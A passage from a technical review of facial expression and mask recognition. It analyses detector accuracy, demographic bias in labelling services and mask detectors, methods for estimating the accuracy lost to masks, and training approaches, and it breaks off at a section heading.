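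Detection scores are lower than classification scores because a detector must also find the face, and it can miss it. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (2026) cites a 2021 YOLO detector with an average precision of 81% on what appears to be the same merged collection that Zhu and colleagues used. *Inclusive Review on Advances in Masked Human Face Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives an accuracy of 90.4% for a small version of YOLOv5 and notes that it has trouble with small objects. That would be a serious weakness on a station camera, where many faces are far away. The review also cites a comparison in which the newer YOLOv8 did better on masks.

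Kantarcı and colleagues measured how much masks impair face detection. MTCNN, a widely used general face detector, scored 85.6 on WIDER, a collection of mostly uncovered faces, and 42.5 on MAFA, where nearly all the faces are covered. On their own collection of pandemic photographs from Twitter, it scored 34.3. A YOLOv5 model that they trained on masks scored 86.8 on the same photographs. An FER system that keeps its old face detector may therefore miss many masked people, whose faces then never reach either classifier.

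They also tested how well detectors work on a new collection of images. For this comparison they used FMLD, which combines MAFA and WIDER and has about 42,000 images, and their Twitter collection of 6,264 images.

| Detector | Trained on | Score on FMLD | Score on the Twitter collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | FMLD | 92.2 | 72.9 |
| YOLOv5 | Twitter collection | 84.5 | 86.9 |
| RetinaFace | FMLD | 91.9 | 60.2 |
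| RetinaFace | Twitter collection | 84.0 | 73.6 |

Training on FMLD instead of the Twitter collection lowered YOLOv5's score on the Twitter photographs by 14 points, while training on the Twitter collection instead of FMLD lowered its score on FMLD by about 8. The Twitter collection, though smaller, prepared the model better for unfamiliar images, and the variety of the data mattered more than the amount. With only 30% of the Twitter training images, YOLOv5 still scored 79.2 on the Twitter test, compared with 72.9 after training on FMLD.

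Kantarcı and colleagues credit the better racial balance of their images. That may be part of the reason, but the Twitter photographs also include crowded scenes and more colours and designs of mask, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

Published results from working cameras seem to be scarce, although developers built systems for live video during the pandemic. *A Real-time Face Mask Detection and Social Distancing System for COVID-19* (2024) reviews several of these systems, including one that used a fixed overhead view to measure the distance between people. The scores in the table come from photographs that people chose to post or publish, which are probably better lit and closer up than surveillance footage.

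### Masks on men and women in commercial labelling services

The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from 2020, when the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson tested image-labelling services from Google, IBM and Microsoft. Its director of data science, Ilinca Barsan, collected 265 pictures of masked men and 265 of masked women, from office snapshots to selfies. Prothom Alo's *Google, IBM, Microsoft AI models fail to curb gender bias* gives these results. A dash means the article has no figure.

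| Service | Label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | Protective equipment (correct) | 36% | – |
| Google Cloud Vision | Duct tape | 15% | 28% |
| Google Cloud Vision | Facial hair | 27% | – |
| IBM Watson | Mask (correct) | 12% | 5% |
| IBM Watson | Gag | – | 23% |
| IBM Watson | Restraint or chains | – | 23% |
| Microsoft Computer Vision | Fashion accessory | 13% | 40% |
| Microsoft Computer Vision | Beard | 12% | – |
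| Microsoft Computer Vision | Lipstick | – | 14% |

Google's service detected duct tape in 28% of the pictures of women and 15% of those of men, although the article's opening says it did so for most of the women. With 265 pictures in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Wiggers (2020) reported in *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs* that Barsan suspected the services had learned from sexist images online. Biometric Update's *Masks mistaken for duct tape, researchers experiment to reduce human bias* quotes Barsan arguing that a problem found at all three companies can't be the fault of one model.

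Another possible cause is the masks themselves, which ranged from home-made cotton to N95 respirators. If more of the women wore patterned cotton, for instance, that would raise their share of "fashion accessory" labels even if the service treated men and women the same. Photographing both groups in the same set of masks would rule this out.

More importantly, these were general labelling services, not trained mask detectors. They choose from a huge vocabulary of objects, and in early 2020 their training pictures probably included few people in medical masks. Their low rates of correct answers, even for men, show that they were poorly suited to the task. The test is a good reason not to use an untested general-purpose model to detect masks, but it doesn't show how large the gap between groups would be in a model trained for the job.

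### Trained detectors by skin colour, gender and age

A detector trained on both MAFA and WIDER could learn to treat a person's apparent race as evidence of a mask, because most of the masked faces in MAFA are Asian and most of the faces in WIDER are Caucasian and uncovered. To avoid this, Kantarcı and colleagues gathered pictures from 56 countries for their Twitter collection and used software to estimate the race, gender and age of the people in them, but their paper doesn't report error rates for any group. The software also worked only on faces that MTCNN could find, which leaves out many of the masked ones.

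Zullich and Santacatterina (2023), in *Assessing Fairness in Open-Source Face Mask Detection Algorithms*, tested whether mask detectors work equally well across sex and skin tone. They went through more than 150 publications on mask detection and found only five with code that worked without further training, then added a sixth detector from GitHub. They labelled 695 faces from the Twitter collection by hand for sex and for dark or light skin. One detector recognised almost no faces. The table gives the results for the other five, with mask recall calculated only over the faces each detector found.

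| Detector | Faces found, dark skin | Faces found, light skin | Mask recall, dark skin | Mask recall, light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Mask-Detection | 46% | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Maskd | 54% | 62% | 99% | 98% |
| MYTR | 16% | 15% | 67% | 72% |
| MOXA | 80% | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| RHF | 93% | 95% | 74% | 87% |

RHF has by far the clearest group gap, a 13-point difference in mask recall between 178 dark-skinned and 341 light-skinned faces. A difference this large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 tests. RHF also did worse on Black people in FairFace, a separate collection of uncovered faces, finding 76% of their faces against an average of about 86% for the other groups. It was otherwise one of the two best detectors, so good overall performance does not guarantee equal performance across groups.

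Zullich and Santacatterina conclude that the other detectors show no substantial bias. That looks right for mask recall, but four of the five found a smaller share of dark-skinned faces than light-skinned ones, three of them by 6 to 8 points. Each of these three gaps is of borderline statistical significance and falls below the threshold the researchers had set for severe bias. But the gaps point the same way as the results of Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), whose *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* tested four general face detectors and found large differences in accuracy by skin tone and gender. Such gaps matter even when mask recall is equal. MOXA has the same mask recall for both groups, but it misses 20% of dark-skinned faces and 14% of light-skinned ones, so it correctly labels a smaller share of dark-skinned people.

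All five detectors also had lower mask recall for women than for men. For four of them the gap was 1 to 3 points, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. For MYTR it was 33 points, but that figure comes from only 50 faces.

False alarms were harder to compare because only 141 of the 695 faces were uncovered, and such a small sample can mislead. MYTR made no false alarms on the 57 uncovered faces it found in the Twitter photographs, but on FairFace, where nobody wears a mask, it reported only masks for 78% of the faces it found. Its developers had compressed it heavily to run on cheap devices, which may have contributed to these errors.

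Zullich and Santacatterina could test age only on FairFace, so they have no figures for how well the detectors recognise masks on older people. RHF found 93% of faces of children under three and 79% of faces of people in their sixties. The six detectors are now old, and more recent tests of mask detectors by skin tone, gender and age appear to be lacking. A buyer who needs to know how a current product's accuracy differs between groups will probably have to test it on enough masked and uncovered faces from each group.

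## Measuring how much accuracy a mask costs

Mask loss is a model's accuracy on uncovered faces minus its accuracy on masked ones, in percentage points. An ideal test would show the model each face with and without a mask, with exactly the same expression. People's expressions always change a little when they put on a mask, so researchers approximate this test. Most draw a mask onto a photograph of an uncovered face. Others cover the lower face with a plain shape or crop it out, and a few use photographs of people wearing real masks.

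### Drawn masks, plain shapes and real cloth

Software that draws synthetic masks starts by finding landmarks on the uncovered face, often the 68 points marked by the free library Dlib. *Self-restrained Triplet Loss for Accurate Masked Face Recognition* (2021) describes a method from NIST, the US standards institute, that draws a coloured shape between these points. The shape can be wide or round, with high, medium or low coverage. *Masked Face Recognition for Secure Authentication* (2020) introduced MaskTheFace. This tool estimates the tilt of the head and adds a chosen type of mask, such as a blue surgical mask or an N95. Zhu and colleagues used another tool, AWFM ("automatic wearing face mask"). Its developers vary the shape of the mask with the direction of the face, according to Castellano, De Carolis and Macchiarulo (2022) in *Automatic facial emotion recognition at the COVID-19 pandemic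 time*.

These tools fail on some faces. *A realistic approach to generate masked faces* (2021) fitted masks to a 3D model of each face and got usable results for 96.8% of one large collection and about 90% of another. Small, blurry pictures are harder to mask. In *MaskTheFER* (2023), Jiang, Hasan and colleagues ran MaskTheFace on FER-2013 and discarded faces that it could not place a mask on confidently, leaving 23,435 of 35,887 images. They kept 72% of the happy faces but only 54% of the sad ones. Sad faces are among the hardest to label, so removing more of them makes the masked test easier. Comparing its score with a published score on the full collection would therefore understate the accuracy lost to masks. Testing the uncovered versions of the same remaining faces, as Castellano and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

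Unlike real cloth, a drawn mask also casts no shadow on the cheeks and doesn't crease or ride up when the wearer smiles. *Masked Face Recognition for Secure Authentication* reports that an identity-recognition system retrained on MaskTheFace images was about as accurate on photographs of real masks. This is reassuring, but recognising a person depends much less on how the cloth moves with the mouth than reading an expression does.

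Leitner, Meurer and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of masks on the recognition of facial expressions*, filmed an actor and an actress making each expression with and without a real surgical mask, and showed the clips to 267 people. Viewers recognised a polite smile, made mainly with the mouth, in 93% of the uncovered clips and 91% of the masked ones. In an earlier experiment that they cite, polite smiles in photographs no longer looked like smiles once a mask was drawn over them. Leitner and colleagues suggest that their viewers recognised the smile because they saw the mask rise and wrinkle. Movement in the visible part of the face may also have helped, since another study they cite found that masks drawn onto video did not make happiness harder to recognise. Still photographs with drawn masks therefore probably overstate how much a mask hides a smile on live video.

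People may also move their faces differently when they know their mouths are covered. In *Mask wearing increases eye involvement during smiling*, Okazaki, Yamanami and colleagues (2021) attached electrodes to the faces of 20 Japanese women. When the women smiled for someone pretending to photograph them, the muscle around the eye was more active with a mask on. There was no significant change when they smiled at the sound of a beep, read aloud or talked. Photographs with a mask drawn on don't show any such adjustment because the person was not wearing a mask when photographed. But since the effect appeared only when the women posed for a picture, it may matter little for people who are unaware of a camera.

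Plain shapes and crops are simpler to make and remove the fabric that might confuse a model, but they can give different results from a mask. Grahlow, Rupp and Derntl (2022), in *The impact of face masks on emotion recognition performance*, showed 790 people faces with and without a drawn surgical mask. Nearly 400 others saw only the upper half of each face, and a similar number saw faces with a skin-coloured blob over the mouth and nose. Happy faces were easier to recognise behind the mask than in either of the other versions. Disgusted faces were harder to recognise behind the mask, perhaps because the other versions left some of the wrinkled nose visible. A rectangle used in testing should therefore cover the same area as a real mask, including the bridge of the nose.

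Photographs of real mask wearers show realistic cloth, shadows and behaviour, but there is usually no matching picture of the same person uncovered. If accuracy differs between these photographs and a separate set of uncovered faces, the cause could be the camera, the lighting or the people rather than the mask. Filming the same people with and without masks, as Leitner and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem. But the two performances may differ, and with only two actors, one unusual performance can change the result a great deal.

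### Labels given before the mask was added

With synthetic masks, the label normally comes from annotators who saw the whole face, but some masked faces look to everyone like a different expression. In *Effect of observer's cultural background and masking condition of target face*, Nagata and Okajima (2024) asked 17 Japanese and Chinese volunteers to label 98 FER-2013 faces with drawn masks and then the same faces uncovered. Individual answers matched the group's most common answer for the uncovered face 75.4% of the time when the face was uncovered and 54.7% of the time when it was masked. The volunteers tended to see surprise in masked faces that the group called fearful when uncovered.

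If a model also labels such a face "surprise", it is wrong by the original label but matches what onlookers see. The original label is right for measuring how much information the mask removes. New labels from people who see only the masked face are better for testing whether software reads masked people as a bystander would. They will probably give a smaller mask loss, because the mask hides the same information from the annotators and the model. Photographs of real mask wearers normally have only labels from people who saw the masked face, so scores on them aren't directly comparable with scores on faces with drawn masks.

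### When only half the faces have masks

Zhu and colleagues report that their joint network for expressions and masks scored 98.56% on CK+ and 77.02% on a masked version of it. Each face in the masked version had only a 50% chance of receiving a mask, so about half of the test faces were uncovered, and the 21.5-point difference is not the loss for masked faces alone.

Let $A_u$ be the accuracy on uncovered faces, $A_m$ the accuracy on masked faces and $p$ the share of faces with a mask. The accuracy on the mixed set, $M$, is a weighted average, and rearranging it gives the mask loss:

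$$M = pA_m + (1-p)A_u \qquad\text{so}\qquad A_u - A_m = \frac{A_u - M}{p}$$

When half the faces have masks, accuracy on the masked faces falls by twice as much as overall accuracy, provided accuracy on the uncovered faces stays the same. On that assumption, the joint network scored 98.56% on the uncovered half and about 55% on the masked half, a drop of 43 points. The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to all the models that Zhu and colleagues tested on CK+.

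| Model | CK+, uncovered | CK+, half masked | Estimated accuracy on masked faces | Estimated mask loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint network | 98.6% | 77.0% | 55% | 43 points |
| CrossViT | 98.7% | 75.3% | 52% | 47 points |
| ViT | 98.3% | 74.4% | 51% | 48 points |
| ResNet50 | 97.2% | 70.0% | 43% | 54 points |
| VGG19 | 96.6% | 68.5% | 40% | 56 points |
| Hand-designed features | 95.0% | 63.6% | 32% | 63 points |

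Accuracy on the mixed set also understates the difference between the models. The joint network leads ResNet50 by 7 points there, but by an estimated 13 points on masked faces.

All these estimates assume that the model was as accurate on the uncovered half of the mixed set as on the original CK+ images. That is reasonable if Zhu and colleagues chose which faces to mask at random and tested the same trained model on both versions of the dataset. If they had retrained it on masked images, it might have become worse at uncovered ones. If it scored 95% on the uncovered half instead of 98.56%, for example, it would have scored 59% on the masked half, a loss of 36 points. The exact share of masks matters less. If each of the 1,508 images had a 50% chance of being masked, the share would normally fall between 47.5% and 52.5%, which puts the joint network's loss between 41 and 45 points.

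Other researchers' results suggest the estimates are about right. Jiang and colleagues list eight models tested on masked versions of CK+, with accuracies from 47% to 64%. The joint network's estimated 55% is in the middle of that range. VGG19 scored 47% in their list, seven points above the 40% estimated here, but the two tests used different images and training.

A score from a mix of masked and uncovered faces applies only where the same share of people wear masks, though the formula can convert it for other places. Using the joint network's estimated loss of accuracy from masks, accuracy would be 97.7% where 2% of people wear masks and 57.6% on a hospital ward where 95% do. Both figures are for posed laboratory faces and would be lower in practice. Because accuracy depends so heavily on how many people wear masks, a supplier should report it separately for masked and uncovered faces.

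Zhu and colleagues also tested their network on a masked version of RAF-DB, again with a 50% chance of a mask on each face, and it scored 64.4%. They don't give its score on uncovered RAF-DB faces, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy the masks removed. The masked half would have scored 39% if the uncovered half scored 90%, or 49% if the uncovered half scored 80%.

### A masked score that is too high

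The joint network scored 77.85% on a masked version of FER-2013, which would be a very good result even without masks. Jiang and colleagues use 73.28% as their benchmark for uncovered FER-2013 faces, and Castellano and colleagues reached 74.3% after removing faces their software could not process. People match the collection's labels only about 65% of the time. The models Jiang and colleagues list scored between 51% and 67% on versions of FER-2013 with a mask on every face.

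Zhu and colleagues don't state what share of the FER-2013 faces received masks. If it was half, as in their other collections, and the uncovered half scored 74%, the masked half would have to score about 82%, which would mean that masks made expressions easier to read. If the masked half instead scored 67%, the best result in the list, the uncovered half would have to score about 89%. Neither score is believable for a collection with such inconsistent labels. Dropping difficult images can't explain the result either, because the masked version has only 278 fewer images than the original.

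All four models scored higher on masked FER-2013 than on masked RAF-DB, although models normally score much higher on RAF-DB. The cause is therefore more likely to be the data or the reporting than the joint network. The two columns of results may have been swapped, in which case the joint network scored 64.4% on FER-2013 and 77.9% on RAF-DB. If it scored 74% and 90% on the unmasked half of each test set, its masked accuracy would be about 55% and 66%, which are both plausible. But the paper's text also gives 77.85% as the FER-2013 score, so this is only a guess. Overlap between the training and test images, or cleaner labels, could also have raised the score. Until someone reproduces the result, it shouldn't count as evidence that the network works well on masked faces.

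### Losses before and after retraining

Abate, Cimmino and colleagues (2022), in *The limitations for expression recognition in computer vision introduced by facial masks*, avoided the problem of mixed test sets by drawing a mask on every face. They tested three publicly available CNNs on uncovered faces, on masked faces, and on masked faces again after retraining each network on masked images. For comparison, they repeated the last two tests with a black bar over the eyes.

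| Model | Test collection | Uncovered | Masked | Masked, retrained | Eyes covered | Eyes covered, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual Masking Network | FER-2013 | 74.1% | 33.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% | 68.5% |
| FER-with-CNNs | FER-2013 | 62.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 45.6% | 56.8% |
| Amending Representation Module | RAF-DB | 90.4% | 45.5% | 82.3% | 74.3% | 84.3% |

Without retraining, masks lowered accuracy by 31 to 45 points. For the Residual Masking Network, the article's text gives a masked accuracy of 35.65%, but its table gives 32.97%. Using the figure in the text would make the loss 38 points instead of 41. Castellano and colleagues cite a similar result by another team, whose model's accuracy on RAF-DB fell from 85.7% to 46.5% with drawn masks. The loss estimated above for the joint network is in the same range.

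The masked scores are even worse than they look, because always answering "happy" would be right for 39% of the faces in the RAF-DB test set. The Amending Representation Module, the most accurate of the three on uncovered faces, scored less than 7 points above that on masked ones.

Retraining recovered between 71% and 82% of the lost accuracy. Retraining can't reveal a hidden mouth, so most of the original loss must have come from the models' lack of training on masked faces. The remaining gap of 8 to 12 points is a better estimate of the accuracy lost because the mask hides information, although improved training might reduce it further.

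This remaining gap compares the original model on uncovered faces with the retrained model on masked faces, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy any single model loses to masks. Abate and colleagues don't report the retrained models' accuracy on uncovered faces, which could have fallen. A system can get both scores only if it keeps both models and uses a mask detector to choose between them, as Castellano and colleagues' system does. The detector's mistakes will then lower the system's accuracy. A buyer offered a single model should ask for scores on uncovered and masked faces from the same version.

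The bars over the eyes lowered accuracy by 16 to 20 points before retraining and by about 6 after it. Abate and colleagues see this as evidence that covering the mouth reduces accuracy more than covering the eyes. Their results suggest this, but the bar also covers a smaller area than the mask, and a plain black strip may cause fewer errors than a drawing of fabric. After retraining, the difference between the two coverings was only 2 to 6 points.

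### Which expressions survive a mask

Experiments on people help explain which expressions a mask affects most, because they show how much of each expression remains in the upper face. They also tend to use professional photographs, with clearer labels than those in internet collections.

In *Face masks impair facial emotion recognition and induce specific emotion confusions*, Rinck, Primbs and colleagues (2022) showed 91 people photographs of 12 actors, each making seven expressions with and without a drawn mask. Masks lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 69.2%. In *Wearing Face Masks Strongly Confuses Counterparts in Reading Emotions*, Carbon (2020) tested 41 people on 12 faces with six expressions, leaving out surprise. Rinck and colleagues report that accuracy in that experiment fell from 90% to 73%. *The impact of briefly observing faces in opaque facial masks* compared separate groups of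 viewers. Those who saw uncovered faces were right 78% of the time, and those who saw masked faces were right 56% of the time. In *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation*, Thomas, von Castell and Hecht (2022) reviewed earlier experiments and found that most reported a loss of around 20%.

Castellano and colleagues trained one ResNet50 on whole FER-2013 faces and another on strips around the eyes. Overall accuracy was 73.2% for whole faces and 63.5% for the strips. Jiang and colleagues drew masks on the faces, cropped the images to the area above the mask and trained a small CNN on them. The CNN reached 61.9% accuracy. They compared this with the published 73.28% for a similar network on uncovered faces, so some of the gap may come from the network or the choice of images.

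The table shows how many percentage points of recall each expression lost. The columns for people give the results of Rinck and colleagues, Carbon, and Leitner and colleagues, in that order.

| Expression | Model, strip around the eyes | Model, crop above a drawn mask | 91 people, photographs | 41 people, photographs | 267 people, video with real masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 10 | 13 | 7 | 24 | 8 (broad smile), 2 (polite smile) |
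| Surprise | 9 | 9 | 9 | – | – |
| Neutral | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 | gain of 1 |
| Anger | 11 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 31 |
| Fear | 6 | 7 | 27 | gain of 1 | 1 |
| Sadness | 8 | 22 | 22 | 13 | 33 |
| Disgust | 15 | gain of 4 | 57 | 50 | 32 |

Recognition of happiness and surprise holds up best when faces are masked. Accuracy on surprise fell by only 9 points in each of the three tests that included it, as might be expected when the raised eyebrows remain visible. Accuracy on happy faces fell further in some tests, but it started so high that they usually remained among the easiest to recognise. In the eye-strip test, the model still recognised 82% of them. Abate and colleagues also found that happy was the best-recognised expression for nearly every model and condition. The exception was the FER-with-CNNs model before retraining, which did better on neutral and surprised masked faces.

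People recognise neutral faces almost as well when the faces are masked, partly because masks make other expressions look neutral. A viewer who therefore answers "neutral" more often will get more of the neutral faces right. Rinck and colleagues found that people mistook masked sadness for neutral more often than the reverse. Jiang and colleagues' model labelled 23% of sad faces neutral, its most common mistake. In Castellano and colleagues' test, 75% of the model's "neutral" answers were correct for whole faces but only 61% for eye strips. Reports of high recall for masked neutral faces should therefore also state how many "neutral" answers were wrong.

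Masks reduce accuracy most for disgust in the two photograph experiments in the table, and Grahlow and colleagues also found the largest drop for disgust. A mask covers the nose and upper lip, and the lowered brows and narrowed eyes that remain visible look angry. *Masked emotions* reports that viewers in Carbon's experiment mistook disgust for anger in almost 40% of cases with a mask and 2% without.

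Models' results for disgust are much less reliable because there are so few examples. Jiang and colleagues had 418 disgusted faces after masking and used 15% of them for testing, or about 63, so the apparent gain of 4 points could come from two or three images. They also list the recall of two other models on masked versions of FER-2013. One recognised 34% of the disgusted faces and the other recognised none, while their own model recognised 68%.

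Results differ most for fear. Masks lowered accuracy by 27 points in Rinck and colleagues' experiment, but by almost nothing in Carbon's or in Leitner and colleagues'. This is probably because, of the three, only Rinck and colleagues included surprise. Fear and surprise both widen the eyes, and the mouth helps to tell them apart. Rinck and colleagues' participants called fearful faces surprised 25% of the time without masks and 57% of the time with them. If an experiment has no surprised faces and doesn't offer "surprise" as an answer, wide eyes point to fear. Grahlow and colleagues, who also left surprise off the list, found only a small loss for fear. Nagata and Okajima's volunteers could choose surprise, and with masks their answers also tended to shift from fear to surprise. The larger loss is more relevant to a system with the usual seven labels, because they include surprise.

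The disagreement over anger and sadness probably has more to do with the people in the pictures. Rinck and colleagues chose actors whose expressions earlier viewers had recognised reliably, and masks lowered recognition of anger by only 2 points. Leitner and colleagues' result depends on one actor, whose masked sadness viewers recognised only 4% of the time, and one actress, whose masked sadness was easier to read. A software test that used only a few people's faces would have the same problem, however many images of each person it included.

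The models lose accuracy more evenly across expressions than people do. This may be because both models learned from cropped faces, while most of the people had little practice at reading expressions without a mouth. FER-2013's inconsistent labels also limit how accurate a model can be on uncovered faces, so there is less accuracy for a mask to remove. For example, the ResNet50 recognised only 54% of uncovered fearful faces.

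Leitner and colleagues also asked viewers to rate how certain they were on a scale of 1 to 7. Certainty fell by about one point on average, and it fell for every masked expression, including fear and neutral, which viewers still recognised. People therefore seem to notice that they have less information. A test of software should check whether the model's confidence falls too, because a system that is wrong half the time but reports 90% confidence is more dangerous than one that reports low confidence.

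### Higher scores from merged labels

*Facial emotion recognition under face mask occlusion using vision transformers* (Maghari and Telbani, 2026) reports 81% accuracy for a large ViT on AffectNet faces with masks drawn by MaskTheFace. Leading models score 66% to 68% on uncovered AffectNet faces, but with seven labels rather than five, so the figures are not directly comparable. Maghari and Telbani merged anger with disgust and fear with surprise, and kept happy, sad and neutral. Their labels do not include contempt, AffectNet's eighth category.

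Merging two labels turns every confusion between them into a correct answer, so if the model's answers stay the same, accuracy can only rise or stay level. Rinck and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading this can be. The table gives people's answers for fearful faces.

| Answer given for a fearful face | Uncovered | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 65% | 38% |
| Surprise | 25% | 57% |
| Either one, counted as "fear or surprise" | 90% | 95% |

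The mask reduced correct answers by 27 points when fear and surprise had separate labels. Merging the labels would have turned this into an apparent 5-point increase, even though people had become much worse at recognising fear. Under the merged label, a model could be completely unable to tell fear from surprise without losing any accuracy.

The mix of expressions also raised Maghari and Telbani's score. Of their roughly 314,000 images, 47% show happy faces and 26% show neutral ones, and their test images have the same proportions. A model that always answered "happy" would therefore score 47%. The usual seven-label AffectNet test has equal numbers of each expression, so the same model would score 14% there. Averaging recall over the five labels gives 77% for the ViT, which is still good, though these labels are the easier ones.

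Maghari and Telbani don't report the ViT's accuracy on uncovered faces or with the original labels, so we can't tell how much masks lowered its accuracy, or how much of its 81% accuracy on masked faces reflects skill at reading them. They also trained a ResNet50 on the same masked faces and labels, and it scored 61%, which is evidence that the ViT was better at this task. The gap may partly reflect the two models' size and pretraining rather than attention.

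Merging emotion categories can make sense when the user doesn't need the lost distinction. A shop that only wants to know whether customers look pleased has little reason to separate anger from disgust. Even then, the overall accuracy can hide failures. Castellano and colleagues trained a model to label masked faces as positive, neutral or negative, and it was right 78% of the time. But it recognised only 31 of the 95 negative faces, labelling 51 as neutral and 13 as positive. A security system would presumably be looking for negative faces, and if it used this model it would miss about two-thirds of them.

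When using merged labels to measure how much a mask lowers accuracy, a tester should merge the labels for uncovered faces too, and also publish the results with the original labels. The tester can calculate both sets of results from the original confusion matrix, without further testing.

### Are models better than people at reading masked faces?

Castellano and colleagues concluded that their eye-strip model was more accurate than human annotators, at 63% against 49%. They picked 43 FER-2013 eye strips for each of seven expressions, 301 in total, and 81 people labelled them through a web page until each image had at least five answers. The researchers kept the 277 images for which most people agreed on an expression, and two psychologists reviewed the resulting labels.

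The model's figures for individual expressions are identical to those for the full test set of more than 3,300 images, so they don't seem to come from the 277 images that people judged. This matters for the overall score because the full set contains many happy faces, which are easy to recognize, while the sample people judged began with equal numbers of each expression. Weighting the recall for each expression equally is fairer, and gives about 61% for the model and 49% for people, which reduces the model's lead from 14 points to 12.

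| Expression | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 57% | 56% |
| Disgust | 32% | 52% |
| Fear | 17% | 48% |
| Happy | 62% | 82% |
| Neutral | 55% | 61% |
| Sadness | 58% | 51% |
| Surprise | 62% | 75% |

The model also had the advantage of training on more than 26,000 FER-2013 images, where it could learn patterns in their labels, whereas the people had to rely on their own idea of each expression. The people also saw tiny grey strips rather than faces behind masks. People often disagree with FER-2013's labels even when they see the whole face, so a score of 49% for a strip around the eyes is not surprisingly low.

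The comparison is therefore good evidence that a model can predict FER-2013 labels from the eye region better than untrained people can, but weaker evidence that the model reads masked faces better in general. A fairer test would compare the model and untrained people on the same new photographs of people in real masks, with labels based on the wearers' expressions without masks.

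## Training a model to cope with hidden faces

Masks made the three CNNs that Abate and colleagues tested less accurate, but retraining on masked faces recovered most of the loss. Other researchers have tried to do better by hiding parts of the image during training, giving covered patches less weight, reconstructing the hidden parts or adding information about the shape of the face. Few of them tested their models on real face masks. Most of their scores come from photographs in which a hand, glasses or a pasted object covers part of the face. These usually leave more of the mouth visible than a mask does.

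### Training on masked faces

The simplest method is to draw masks on the training photographs and train as usual. Zheng, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating eyebrow and eye state information for facial expression recognition*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this method. They trained Swin, a transformer that limits self-attention to small windows of patches, once on uncovered faces and once on faces with large synthetic masks, and tested both versions on both kinds of face. They merged the expressions into positive, neutral and negative. The figures are the average recall across these three labels, so guessing would score 33%. LFW is a collection of internet photographs that other researchers had labelled by hand.

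| Training faces | Tested on uncovered faces | Tested on masked faces |
|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, uncovered | 87.5% | 56.5% |
| RAF-DB, masked | 67.9% | 79.1% |
| LFW, uncovered | 72.5% | 43.6% |
| LFW, masked | 59.7% | 61.5% |

On RAF-DB, training on masked faces raised a model's score on them by 23 points but lowered its score on uncovered faces by 20. A model trained this way would therefore do better overall than one trained without masked faces only where more than about 46% of people wear masks.

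The two models trained on uncovered faces also failed in different ways. The RAF-DB model recognised 88% of negative masked faces but only 41% of neutral and positive ones. The LFW model recognised 98% of neutral masked faces, 18% of positive ones and 15% of negative ones. A mask can therefore bias one model towards "negative" and another towards "neutral".

One way to avoid the loss on uncovered faces is to keep both models and use a mask detector to choose between them, as Castellano and colleagues' system does. *MGFace* (2026) describes a similar system for identifying people. It depends on the detector, and for masked people it uses a fixed crop of the upper face, which works less well if the face is badly aligned or the person is wearing sunglasses.

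The other way is to train one model on a mixture of masked and uncovered faces. Zheng and colleagues didn't try this, but *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* reports a similar experiment on judging whether two photographs show the same person. Putting masks on 15% of the training faces raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on masked faces from 72.6% to 85.0%, while its accuracy on uncovered faces hardly changed (98.3% to 98.2%). Recognising a person is a different task, but the result suggests that Swin got worse at uncovered faces because it no longer trained on any, and that a mixture would avoid most of that decline.

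Drawing masks onto photographs of faces also removes difficult images from the dataset. Zheng and colleagues started with 15,339 RAF-DB faces and kept 9,838, because their software could not find the face in the rest. A model trained and tested on the remaining images is never shown the blurred or turned faces that a camera will capture.

### Hiding patches during training

Patch hiding blanks out parts of each training picture, so the model can't rely on any one area. It needs no drawn masks and also works without expression labels. In *Occluded Facial Expression Recognition using Self-supervised Learning*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2022) added random coverings to unlabelled faces so that the model could learn features that remain usable despite them.

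In *Improving Facial Expression Recognition with a Focal Transformer*, Ke, Liao and Hsia (2025) chose the patches more carefully. They used an already trained model to map which areas of each face mattered for its expression. They then hid patches inside and outside those areas, but always left some important ones visible. Accuracy on RAF-DB was 89.08% with this method and 88.89% without it, a difference of about six faces out of 3,068. Hiding between 2% and 25% of the patches worked best, and hiding 50% to 75% lowered accuracy to 88.69%.

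These results provide little evidence about masked faces, because Ke and colleagues tested only on the ordinary RAF-DB test set. According to *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026), a mask conceals 40% to 60% of the face. The amount of hiding in training that works best for mostly uncovered test faces could easily be too little for masked ones. The rule of always leaving some important patches visible may not help either, since a mask covers the whole mouth at once. Hiding the entire lower face in some of the training pictures would make more sense for masks.

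### Giving covered patches less weight

A model can also learn to filter the picture before classifying it. Li, Sui and colleagues (2021), in *MVT*, trained a small transformer to do this. (The M stands for "mask", but it refers to hidden patches, not face masks.) During training, the small transformer covers up parts of a face, and a second transformer tries to read the expression from what is left. The first one's training minimises

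$$\text{Var}(p) + |\bar{M} - m|$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities that the second transformer gives to the expressions, $\bar{M}$ is the average amount of covering per patch and $m$ is a target, 15% for RAF-DB. The variance is lowest when every expression gets the same probability, in other words when the covering has removed all useful evidence. The target stops the small transformer from simply covering everything, so it has to find the patches that matter most. The finished model then reverses the pattern, keeping those patches and darkening background and obstructions.

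The filter raised accuracy on RAF-DB from 86.7% to 87.9%. On RAF-DB test faces with something in front of them, the complete model scored 85.2%, compared with 80.2% for a baseline and 82.7% to 84.0% for three other designs. But the baseline is a different network from an earlier paper, and there is no score on covered faces for the same transformer without its filter, so the five-point lead could come from the transformer, its pretraining, or a further step that corrects suspicious training labels.

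*Patch attention convolutional vision transformer for facial expression recognition with occlusion* (2023) uses a hybrid model, PACVT. A CNN extracts features, a small network weights them by region, and a ViT then combines them. The abstract reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on the covered faces in three datasets.

Both designs learn their weights from expression labels, with no labels for which patches are covered. If the training set contains few masks, the mouth area will usually be informative during training, so the model may still give it a high weight when a mask covers it.

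### Separating the mask from the skin

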